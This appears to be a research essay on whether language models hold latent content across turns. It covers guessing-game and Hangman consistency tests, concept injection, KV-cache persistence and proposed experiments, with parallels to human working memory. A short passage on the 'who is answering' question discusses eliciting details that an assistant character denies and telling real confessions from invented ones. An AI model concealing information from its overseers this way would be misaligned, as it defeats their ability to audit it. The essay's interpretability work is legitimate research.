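
### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the person gives up and the chatbot says the object was a tennis ball, which fits all its earlier answers. The person then regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot says it was an orange, which fits just as well.

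Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. Each answer rules out some possibilities, and the chatbot picks one of the rest only when someone asks it to reveal the object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a version that the physicist John Wheeler described. In Wheeler's version, the other players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each only has to give an answer that leaves at least one word consistent with all the answers so far.

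The argument is strong because the tokens determine the activations, so everything the network computed before the reveal was the same both times. If those activations had contained one definite object, and the reply had depended on it, both replies should have named it. The activations may still have made the tennis ball more likely than the orange, which would be a weaker kind of latent content. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on what the network represents internally.

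The test can also provide evidence only against an earlier choice, not for one. Getting the same answer repeatedly isn't evidence that the chatbot chose earlier, because if the software always took the most likely token, the chatbot would say "tennis ball" every time, even if it had first arrived at the tennis ball when asked to reveal the object.

The argument also doesn't apply to everything a network might hold. Facts in the weights persist however many times a reply is regenerated, so a model that knows the capital of Connecticut will keep naming Hartford. Content can also exist within a single reply, as "Texas" did while the model was working out "Austin". The guessing game concerns content that has to last from the moment the chatbot claims to have chosen until a later question. Unless the model writes that content down, it can only be stored in the key-value cache.

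### Ten answers that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the guessing game into a measurement. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and not reveal it. After an acknowledgement that it had done so, they asked a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked about each number 200 times, each time in a separate conversation, and tested 17 models.

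If a model picks a number before it receives the question, and answers truthfully, then:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Suppose a model picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%. It should say "yes" 60% of the time when asked about 7, 40% of the time when asked about 3, and never when asked about any other number. These rates must add up to 100% because, whatever the model picks, "yes" is the correct answer to exactly one of the ten possible questions.

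For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. Seven of them never output "yes" in 2,000 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.98, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 1.195.

A model that held a number could still produce a low total. The user had asked it to keep the number secret, so a model that held 7 might still have answered "no". Huang and colleagues accept that their test assumes honesty. A total close to one doesn't prove that the model held a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

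The distribution of GPT-4o's "yes" answers is more informative than their total. It said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of attempts, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The text before the question was the same in every conversation, so the activations there were also the same, apart from rounding. Any number stored in them would have been the same each time, and a truthful model would always have said "yes" to that number and never to the others. So either GPT-4o had not settled on a number or its answers didn't reliably depend on it.

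When the researchers made token selection less random, the share of "yes" answers rose to 89.5% for 7 and fell to 8.5% for 6. That looks much more like a fixed choice, but a model that held no number and merely rated 7 the most plausible when asked would give the same result.

### Contradictions and a number trick

In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A game ended in failure when no object on the researchers' list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of 200 games without failing, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed every game.

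The researchers attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their control experiment casts doubt on this. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79% of games when they told it the object at every question, and in 72.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. Most of the failures therefore remained when the model didn't have to store the object itself.

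The last test resembled a magician's number trick. The model had to think of four numbers and then, without writing them down, duplicate them, move some around, set one aside and discard others. The steps guarantee that the last number left equals the one set aside, whatever the original four were. Without written reasoning, no model named two matching numbers in more than 26% of 150 attempts. Of the models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini 96.7% of the time.

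A model that can reason in writing before its final answer can choose four numbers at the last question and work through the entire trick then, so those high scores are not evidence that the models held the numbers from the start. Huang and colleagues make much the same point when they call written reasoning a way around the problem.

### Playing Hangman in several branches at once

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether a model keeps to one secret. The model hosts a game of Hangman, in which it has to choose a word and show where each correctly guessed letter belongs. After four turns, the researchers fork the conversation. In one branch they ask the model to reveal the word. In each of the others they ask about one of five candidates, for example "Is the secret word 'cake'?" The candidates are the revealed word and four others that should fit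 the game so far.

A model passes if it says "yes" to the word it revealed and "no" to the other four. The researchers sorted the failures into four types:

- **Leakage**: the model gives the secret away before the fork.
- **Over-confirmation**: it says "yes" to the revealed word and also to at least one other.
- **State substitution**: it says "no" to the revealed word and "yes" to a different one.
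- **All denial**: it says "no" to every candidate.

They also ran a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms. Each model played each game 50 times. The table compares ordinary chat models with models that had a private memory, short notes that the model rewrote after every turn and the user never saw.

| Model | Hangman, no memory | Hangman, private memory | Illness, no memory | Illness, private memory |
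|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

The Hangman scores without memory are close to what guessing could produce. A model that said "yes" to each candidate at random 20% of the time would pass in 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 8% of games. Existing memory systems, which save and look up parts of the public conversation, did no better, at 0–14%. In Hangman, keeping all of the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns worked about as well as the notes but took roughly ten times as much text.

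Private memory works because the software puts the notes back into the prompt at each turn, so the model reads the secret as part of its input. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested a similar fix in a footnote. The success of private memory shows that models can follow a written record, but it doesn't show whether they can hold a word in their activations alone.

In a November 2025 trial, Gemini 3 chose the word "galaxy", according to the summary of its reasoning. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini answered no, because by then its reasoning gave the word as "jungle". The software had presumably discarded the earlier reasoning between the two turns, as standard chat interfaces do, leaving no record of the first word.

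### What the Hangman proof rules out

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent which sees only the public conversation can't keep a secret open and stay consistent with it. In a game of Hangman, the argument goes like this:

1. The pattern so far is "_ a _ e", and the conversation fits both "cake" and "game".
2. The user guesses K. If the secret is "cake", the right reply is yes. If it is "game", the right reply is no.
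3. The agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so its probability of saying "yes" is also the same in both.
4. That probability can't be 100% and 0% at once. The agent must therefore risk a wrong reply in at least one of the two cases.

Each step is correct, but the argument depends on two games having the same transcript and different secrets. A program whose secret is always "planet" never produces two such games. It has no private memory, the transcript leaves other words open for anyone who doesn't know how the program works, and all its replies fit "planet". Baldelli and colleagues define consistency as agreement with some fixed secret, so the program meets both of the conditions that, according to the theorem, can't be met together. They prove only that no such agent can be consistent with every possible secret.

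The secret could also vary between games. A program could use a fixed rule to derive the word from the user's opening message, so that "Hello" led to one word and "Good evening" to another. A language model's weights could in principle contain such a rule. The secret-word models that Cywiński and colleagues trained come close to the simpler case of one secret for every game, since each model has one word fixed in its weights. Baldelli and colleagues remark that a model with a fixed prompt and no randomness would always settle on the same secret.

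So the proof rules out a secret that the agent chooses at random and that leaves no trace in the conversation. Gemini's "galaxy" was such a secret, because it existed only in reasoning that the software seems to have discarded. A secret already fixed by the weights and the opening prompt remains possible. The proof also does not show whether a model's activations contain a secret, because identical transcripts produce identical activations.

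Most of the models tested don't seem to use this loophole, though. GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" more than any other word when asked to reveal its secret, and the opening message was the same in every game, yet it passed only 12% of the time. Its preference for that word evidently didn't control its answers in the other branches. A higher pass rate still wouldn't have shown whether it had stored the word earlier or arrived at it separately in each branch.

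### Planting a concept in the activations

In the guessing games, nobody knows whether the model is holding anything. Other researchers have put content into a model's activations and then asked the model about it. Lindsey calls this concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The work first appeared in October 2025, together with Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

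Lindsey built a vector for a concept such as "dust" by recording a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its residual stream, and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the concept correctly.

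Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The vectors didn't make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", which suggests that the detections weren't just a general bias toward "yes". The model also detected random vectors less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength.

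In this experiment, Lindsey kept adding the vector while the model read the question and wrote its reply, so the result concerns content present during one reply and doesn't show that anything lasted from before the question. The same is true of a test in which models represented a word such as "aquariums" while copying an unrelated sentence, much like the silent arithmetic in the Jacobian lens experiments.

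Another of Lindsey's experiments does involve content from an earlier turn. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, the model was more likely to say that the word was intentional. Injecting a different concept had less effect, and injecting bread only during the later question did not make the model more likely to say this. The text of the conversation was the same with or without the injection, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations.

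### A concept removed before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) designed a more direct test with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, and stored the resulting keys and values in the cache. They removed the injection before asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

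With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then expanded the prompt with a document that explained how earlier activations can influence later ones and described Lindsey's findings. With this document, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

In a separate test, the model had to say which of nine concepts had been injected. The cue listed all nine, so it favoured none of them. Decoys serve a similar purpose in a Concealed Information Test. Under the best of 24 prompts, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. That is roughly like narrowing nine options to three. The model identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

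These results show that content absent from the text can pass through the cache from one turn to a later answer, but not that a model stores its own choice there when asked to think of a number.

The detection result, 39.9% against 0.8%, is also less clear-cut than it looks. Injection hardly affected answers to simple factual questions, but it moved answers to confusing ones, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by as much as 25.8 percentage points. Under several of the prompts, it moved these answers more than it moved the answers about injection. The document that helped Qwen also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

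### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could also detect injected concepts. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But the models often noticed an injection and named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. "Apple" also turned up often when a version of Claude Opus 4 reported injections that hadn't happened, and Qwen3-235B named it more than any other word in Hangman. It may just be the word models produce when they have nothing specific to report.

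Models may also differ in how readily they say "yes". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a mechanism in which signs of an injection suppress a default "no". When they removed directions associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Part of the increase probably comes from the model saying "yes" more readily, but the gap between injected and control trials also grew, from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points.

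Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models respond to anything unusual. The models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the input text. This is a serious objection to the claim that models monitor their own internal states, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they don't claim to have shown such monitoring.

The objection matters less to the question of whether anything was held before the cue. A concept can persist in the cache and affect a later answer even if the model cannot identify where it came from. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that naming the right concept from a list shows only that the effects of the injection persist. Persistence is the question here, so the nine-concept test is better evidence than the detection rates. Picking "death" from a shuffled list requires information about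 the concept, while a vague disturbance could produce a "yes".

### Removing the answer before the question

The guessing games show that the models tested usually don't commit to a choice that controls their later answers. The planted concepts show that the cache could carry such a choice. Neither result is evidence against a model holding facts in its weights, which a question may legitimately bring out. Cases in which a model gives the same answer in every fork are disputed, because the model may have held the answer all along or worked it out again each time.

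Huang et al. and Baldelli et al. judged their models by the text the models produced, so a better experiment would examine the activations before the first question. Suppose a model says it has thought of an animal. Researchers could save the cache at that point and continue from it in separate forks, asking for the animal's name in one, whether it has fur in another and whether it can swim in a third. If the answers don't fit a single animal, the model probably hadn't settled on one.

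If the answers all fit a frog, the researchers could apply the Jacobian lens to the saved activations and see whether "frog" appears. They could then remove the direction for "frog" from those activations, rebuild the rest of the cache to match, and ask the same questions again. As a control, they would remove the direction for another animal. Planting a different animal would be weaker evidence, for the same reason that steering is.

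If the answers stopped fitting a frog only when "frog" was removed, the model must have stored its choice before the question and used it. If they still fit a frog, either the model could work out the same choice again from the opening message, or it had kept another copy that the lens missed. Repeating the removal until no probe could find "frog" would make a missed copy less likely.

The same experiment would work for the marzipan cake. Researchers would remove "almonds" from the activations for the recipe, then ask the model whether the cake was safe for a guest with a nut allergy. If the model still warned about almonds, the word "marzipan" and the question would have been enough to produce the warning, even if a lens had shown almonds in those activations before the removal.

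## Where the comparison with human experiments holds and where it fails

In Sperling's experiment, the letters had vanished before the tone sounded, so people could only report from what their brains had kept. Asking a language model about a recipe it has just processed resembles this test, except that the recipe is still available. The key-value cache holds entries for all its tokens, and the model can attend to them as it processes the question.

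This is the most serious difference between the two kinds of experiment. There are others, and some of them make the network easier to study than a person:

| Assumption in human experiments | Status in a transformer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The original material has gone when the cue arrives | False, because the cache keeps every token | A right answer may come from consulting the text again |
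| The cue doesn't supply the content | Often false, because a cue in words has a meaning | Researchers need to test the cue on its own |
| A failure to detect the content means something | Weak, because the record is complete but a reader can still miss things | "Silent" describes the reader, not the network |
| The cue caused the improvement, not an earlier question | Easy to check with forks | Order effects disappear |
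| The stored trace fades with time | False, though other tokens can crowd it out | A late cue can't work by rescuing a fading trace |
| The one who reports is the one who took in the material | Doubtful, because training shapes the speaker | A new speaker's answer is evidence about the network only |

### Nothing is active between tokens

The network computes nothing between tokens. At each new position, the residual stream starts from a vector for the new token alone. Anything the network has computed about earlier text can reach that position only through attention, which reads it from the cache.

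The cache therefore plays the role that changed connections play in theories of activity-silent memory. A neutral phrase such as "Here is the next question" is a fair counterpart to the bull's-eye in Wolff and colleagues' pinging experiment, because any difference in the phrase's activations must come from the cache.

Researchers still dispute whether continuing activity in the brain carries a memory that seems to have disappeared. Transformers have no continuing activity, but it is an open question whether their cached entries contain "almonds", already worked out, or only "marzipan".

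Researchers can also copy the whole cache without any noise, which nobody can do with a brain. If a model answers the same question differently after two different recipes, the cause must be somewhere in the recorded numbers, apart from chance in the choice of tokens. A probe that finds nothing there is either the wrong kind of probe or applied to the wrong part of the cache.

A reader can fail because the network has changed the format of the content. In *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every step. Each network received two colours at two locations. After a delay, a retro-cue showed which location mattered, and after another delay the network had to report the colour at that location. The connections did not change during a trial, so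 activity had to carry the memory.

Before the cue, the colours at the two locations occupied roughly perpendicular planes in the space of activations. After it, the cued colours occupied roughly parallel planes, so a single readout worked for either location. The networks achieved this by rotating one plane and leaving the other in place. A probe fitted to the rotated plane before the cue could easily have failed afterwards, although the colour was still there. The uncued colour also remained, even though the task never required it again. Piwek and colleagues trained new classifiers on activity after the cue, and these told pairs of uncued colours apart 98% of the time.

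### Cues made of words

Sperling's tone had nothing to do with any particular letter. A question about nuts is different, because someone who has never seen the recipe might still guess almonds. Researchers can estimate how much of the answer depends on the earlier text by asking the same question without it:

gain = log₂ P(answer | text and cue) − log₂ P(answer | cue alone)

If the network outputs "almonds" 80% of the time with the recipe and 40% of the time without it, the gain is only 1 bit. If a vaguer question, such as "Is there anything I should tell my guests?", produces a warning about nuts 80% of the time with the recipe and 1% without it, the gain is 6.3 bits. A large gain shows that the recipe mattered, but not when the network drew the conclusion.

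Questions that name the answer are harder to interpret. A burglar's response to the word "teapot" points to an earlier memory because nothing else makes a teapot stand out from the decoys. In Dingeto's version of the test for language models, the network processes the word "sheep" just after a question about feta, so it can evaluate the two together at that point. A high score for "sheep" is still good evidence that the weights link sheep's milk to feta, but not that the activations represented sheep before the options appeared. This hardly matters when researchers are testing for a fact in the weights. But if they want to know what the network had already concluded from a particular text, the test would be worthless if the network evaluated the answer only after seeing the options.

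A cue can supply part of a memory and still help test for the rest. *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory* describes a model that stores items silently, in fast-changing connections between units for single features and units for combinations of features. In the simulation, briefly presenting one feature of a stored item made the whole item active again. If the cue was the item's colour, only the other features, such as its orientation, would count as recovered. The same rule applies to text. A researcher who asks a model about "the nuts in the cake" can give it credit for saying "almonds", but not for knowing that there are nuts.

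### Forgetting without decay

In many theories of human working memory, memories degrade over time. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* describes silent memories that slowly fade unless the neurons fire again and refresh them. In *A neural model of retrospective attention in visual working memory*, Bays and Taylor (2018) fitted a model to people's performance with retro-cues. Their results are consistent with a retro-cue protecting the cued item from decay or drift.

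That explanation can't apply to a transformer, because delay alone doesn't degrade its cache. Unless the software discards or compresses part of the cache, an entry contains the same numbers after ten thousand further tokens.

An entry can still become harder to use, because the shares of attention always add up to one. Suppose the entry for "marzipan" matches a query with a score of 5, and n other entries each have a score of 0:

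share = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

With 100 other entries, the share is 60%. With 10,000, it is 1.5%. The entry hasn't changed, but its competitors have outnumbered it.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that most human forgetting is of this kind. They cite an experiment in which people learned where words had appeared. As time passed, people recalled fewer locations, but they recalled those as precisely as before. If memories faded gradually, precision should have fallen too. This evidence concerns longer-lasting memories, though, and doesn't rule out decay in the brief traces that pinging is supposed to reveal.

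### One state, several cues

Answering a question can change what a person remembers, so the order of the questions matters. With a network, experimenters can avoid this problem by asking each question from a separate copy of the same saved cache.

Gong, Belledonne and Yildirim (2026), in *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits*, show the value of running a trial twice from the same state, using a computer model of human working memory. In the model, activity represents how strongly a memory is held, and fast-changing connections represent how uncertain that strength is. In each of 100 simulated trials, they stored a set of coloured items once and then ran the delay twice from the same state, with and without a retro-cue. The strength of the memory changed in much the same way in both runs, but the uncertainty about that strength fell with the cue and rose without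 it. Since both runs started from the same state, the cue must have caused the difference. In an experiment on people, researchers could only have compared averages over separate trials.

Forks of one saved state are not independent samples. Asking that state a hundred questions is like interviewing one witness a hundred times. The answers can reveal a great deal about how the network processed one recipe, but a general claim needs many recipes.

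### Who is answering

In Sperling's experiment, the same person saw and named the letters, and had no reason to hide any. A chat model usually answers as a character shaped by training, the helpful assistant. Some second cues have the model answer as a different character, such as the unbiased AI that Casademunt and colleagues used with censored models.

If the new speaker gives accurate details that the assistant denied, and those details are too specific to guess, the network must contain them. But the same weights produce both speakers, and neither has a private memory, so this doesn't show that the assistant was hiding the details the way a burglar hides a theft.

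Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat an invented confession as a real one. A model will readily write a confession for a character who has done nothing, because confessions are a kind of text it can continue. A researcher can check for this by giving the same cue to a model that has nothing to confess. If that model confesses just as often, the confessions are not evidence that the first model is hiding something.

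### Attention as memory retrieval

The closest parallel between transformers and human memory is mathematical. In symbols, attention works like this:

share of entry n = softmax of (q · kₙ / √D)

retrieved vector = sum over all entries of (share × vₙ)

Here q is the query, kₙ and vₙ are the key and value of entry n, and D is the length of the key vector. Gershman and colleagues show that several older models of human memory fit the same scheme. One of them, which Teuvo Kohonen proposed in 1972, leaves out the softmax and weights each entry by q · kₙ. All of these models compare a cue with everything in memory at once and use similarity to determine what is retrieved.

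Separating keys from values allows each to be suited to its purpose, as in a book, where the index needs terms that are easy to tell apart and the pages need to contain the full explanation. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the brain makes a similar division, with keys in the hippocampus, a region essential for remembering events, and values in the cortex.

The researchers support this with the "feeling of knowing". People who can't answer a trivia question can often predict whether they would recognise the answer, and people can judge whether a question is answerable in less time than they take to answer it. This makes sense if a query can match a key without retrieving the value. People would then also hold latent content that no cue could make them report, namely the keys, because the brain would use them only to find memories. But the researchers call their links between brains and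 networks speculative.

The researchers also simulated the revival of a silent memory. They trained a small network to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart, which it did with about 99% accuracy, and then trained it on pictures of T-shirts and trousers. Its accuracy on digits fell to about 9%. A layer's trained weights equal its starting weights plus a contribution from each training step. Each contribution pairs the layer's input, called the key, with an error signal, called the value. When the researchers multiplied the contributions from the digit training by a large enough number, the network could classify digits again without retraining.

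This shows that later learning had overwhelmed the earlier contributions without deleting them. The method is less helpful for finding hidden content in a network that someone else trained, because the researchers had to know which contributions came from the digits, and the finished weights contain only the total of all contributions. Strengthening the old contributions is also close to teaching the network the digits again.

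### Swapping keys and values in language models

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested the key-value account on seven open language models. They paired prompts that had the same structure and length but different answers, much like "The capital of Connecticut is" and "The capital of Tennessee is". While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other:

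| Replaced | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Values only | The model gave the other prompt's answer in 50–90% of cases, depending on the model |
| Keys only | It gave the right answer in only about 30–40% of cases, and did not switch to the other prompt's answer |
| Both | It gave the other prompt's answer every time |

The researchers interpret these results to mean that values store content and keys serve as addresses. In this view, a model with the wrong values retrieves content that doesn't belong to the prompt, while a model with the wrong keys has the right content but can't retrieve it, as when a person has a word on the tip of their tongue.

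The result for values alone is the most informative. The result of replacing both keys and values is almost inevitable, because if the two prompts end in the same word, all the information about which state is meant comes from the replaced keys and values. The result for keys alone has a more mundane explanation. Mismatched keys scatter attention across the wrong tokens, which would disrupt almost any task.

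In a second experiment, Dinh and colleagues used passages from well-known books that the models could continue word for word. They chose keywords, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and set their keys to zero in a few attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer. In all models except the two Llama 2 models, this damaged recitation more than zeroing the keys for random words did. In Olmo 2, where the researchers changed every head, zeroing the keys for the keywords sharply reduced recitation, while zeroing them for random words hardly affected it.

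So a few distinctive words act as retrieval cues. But the model retrieved a book from its weights, and the cues were in the prompt from the start. Neither experiment tests whether a network had reached a conclusion about a text and kept it until it was asked a question.

Setting a keyword's key to zero also doesn't fully remove it from attention, though Dinh and colleagues treat this as equivalent to stopping other words from attending to it. A key of zero gives a score of zero, which softmax turns into a positive share of attention. If a keyword and two other tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the keyword gets 67% of the attention. With its key at zero, the scores are 0, 1 and 0, and the keyword still gets 21%. To remove it completely, researchers have to set its score to minus infinity, which makes its share zero.

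### Networks built to store things silently

Researchers can't yet measure the strength of all the relevant connections in a living brain, but they can build a network with fast-changing connections and see whether it uses them. For *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (2018), Masse, Yang and colleagues trained 20 recurrent networks to indicate whether two directions of motion matched. Each network received one of eight directions for half a second, waited one second, then received another direction. Training penalized high activity, which favored other ways of storing the first direction.

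The strength of each connection depended on recent activity:

strength ∝ available transmitter × probability of release

Transmitter is the chemical that carries a signal from one neuron to the next. Firing uses some of it up but also makes release more likely, so the connection becomes weaker or stronger for up to a few seconds, depending on which effect is larger. Suppose a burst of firing reduces the available transmitter from 1 to 0.8 but raises the probability of release from 0.15 to 0.45. Multiplying the two gives the average amount released per signal, which rises from 0.15 to 0.36. The connection is then more than twice as strong as before, and it stays stronger for a short time after the neuron stops firing.

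At the end of the delay, a classifier could read the first direction perfectly from the connections in all 20 networks. Its accuracy from the activity was below 40% in every network, and in 15 of them it was close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

To find out which store the networks used, Masse and colleagues restarted each trial at the moment the second direction appeared, giving the network either the activity or the connection strengths from a different trial. In 14 of the 15 networks with apparently silent memories, replacing the activity made no significant difference, while replacing the connection strengths reduced performance to about chance. This is much better evidence for silent storage than any ping has provided, because the researchers could replace each store separately.

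The memories faded, and no network could do the task silently with a delay of 2.5 seconds. Silent storage also wasn't enough when the second direction had to be 90° clockwise from the first. All 20 networks then kept some of the information in their activity, and replacing either the activity or the silent store harmed performance. The researchers conclude that the brain probably needs continuing activity to transform a memory, though not to keep it. This limit doesn't apply to transformers, which can transform information while processing a token and leave the result in the cache, where it stays without continuing activity.

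Other models show how little we can infer from behaviour or recordings alone. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* (2022), Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues trained networks with and without fast-changing connections. Both kinds kept their memories when distractors appeared, so good performance doesn't reveal where a memory is stored. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* simulates a pinging experiment with neurons that fire around each stimulus but not in between. Silent storage could explain such recordings, but continuous activity might too, as Schneegans and Bays argued for brain scans.

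In an extreme case, a network holds information while every neuron is silent. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (Khanjanianpak and Valizadeh, 2026) simulates 2,000 randomly connected neurons and briefly activates 2% of them. Activity spreads and then stops completely, but in some runs it restarts without new input, because connections remain active for a few steps after a neuron fires. At the first silent moment, activity is zero in every run, so only the state of the connections can show which runs will restart. A restart can be predicted almost perfectly by counting the excitatory neurons that can be triggered and whose own outgoing connections have expired, which leaves them free to have a new effect. The connections store only whether activity will return, which is much less than the memory of a colour. But the case shows why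 a complete record matters, because a recording of activity alone would miss this information.

### A second-cue experiment on a language model

Researchers can run the same kind of test on transformers that Masse and colleagues used, and it can address the problem that the text stays available. Suppose they want to know whether a model works out something that a story implies but doesn't state. They write several hundred short stories like this: "The ferry leaves at six. The crossing takes two hours. The captain has a red beard, and gulls follow the boat." This story implies that the ferry arrives at eight. The times vary at random between stories, so the model can't know them from its training.

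The experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model to the end of the story, save the cache, and look for "eight" in the activations after "two hours". The Jacobian lens would be a better tool for this than a linear probe, which could add the two numbers itself.
2. Fork the conversation. In one branch, add a neutral cue, "Here is the next question", and look for "eight" again. In four others, ask when the ferry arrives, when it leaves, how long the crossing takes and what colour the captain's beard is.
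3. Ask the same questions after a version of the story that leaves out the times. This shows how often the model would be right by guessing.
4. Return to the saved cache and block the tokens of the question and answer from attending to "six" and "two". Then ask all four questions again. The tokens after those two words stay as they were, including anything the network had already worked out from them.
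5. Unblock the numbers, block the tokens that come after "two" instead, and repeat the questions about times. As a control for both kinds of blocking, block the same number of tokens elsewhere.

The main outcomes would mean the following:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The model gives the right arrival time about as often without the times in the story | The question or guessing supplies the answer, so the test shows nothing about storage |
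| With the numbers blocked, it loses all three times | It needed the original numbers, and probably added them only after the question |
| With the numbers blocked, it keeps the arrival time but loses the other two | It had worked out the arrival time and stored it before the question |
| With the numbers blocked, it keeps all three times | Later tokens may hold copies of the numbers, which it could have added after the question |
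| With the later tokens blocked, it loses only the arrival time | It relied on a stored result and did not work it out again |
| With the numbers blocked, it also forgets the beard | Blocking has disrupted the model in general, so the result is unusable |

Suppose a guess has about a 10% chance of being right on each question about times. If the model, with the numbers blocked, were still right about the arrival 70% of the time but about the departure and the crossing only 12% of the time, it must have combined the numbers in advance. Scores of 70%, 65% and 68% on the same three questions would not show whether it had. Researchers cannot make this comparison in people, because they cannot delete the letters someone saw while keeping what the person had concluded from them.

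The readings in the first two steps would help explain the answers. If the lens shows "eight" before the question, but the model can no longer give the arrival time when the numbers are blocked, then the network had computed the result but couldn't use it. One possible reason is that each layer can attend only to what the earlier tokens had computed by that layer. In a model with 34 layers, if "eight" first appears after layer 25, the tokens of the question have only nine layers left in which to use it.

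"Eight" might also appear only after the neutral cue. Either the first reading missed it, or the network used the extra tokens to do the addition. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by blocking the neutral cue from attending to the numbers as well. If "eight" still appeared, and the model could no longer report the departure or the crossing time, the result must have been in the later tokens already.

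A negative result would apply only to stories of this kind. A network may not need the arrival time when the story goes on to describe gulls, but it might compute it if a passenger had to catch a train at half past eight.
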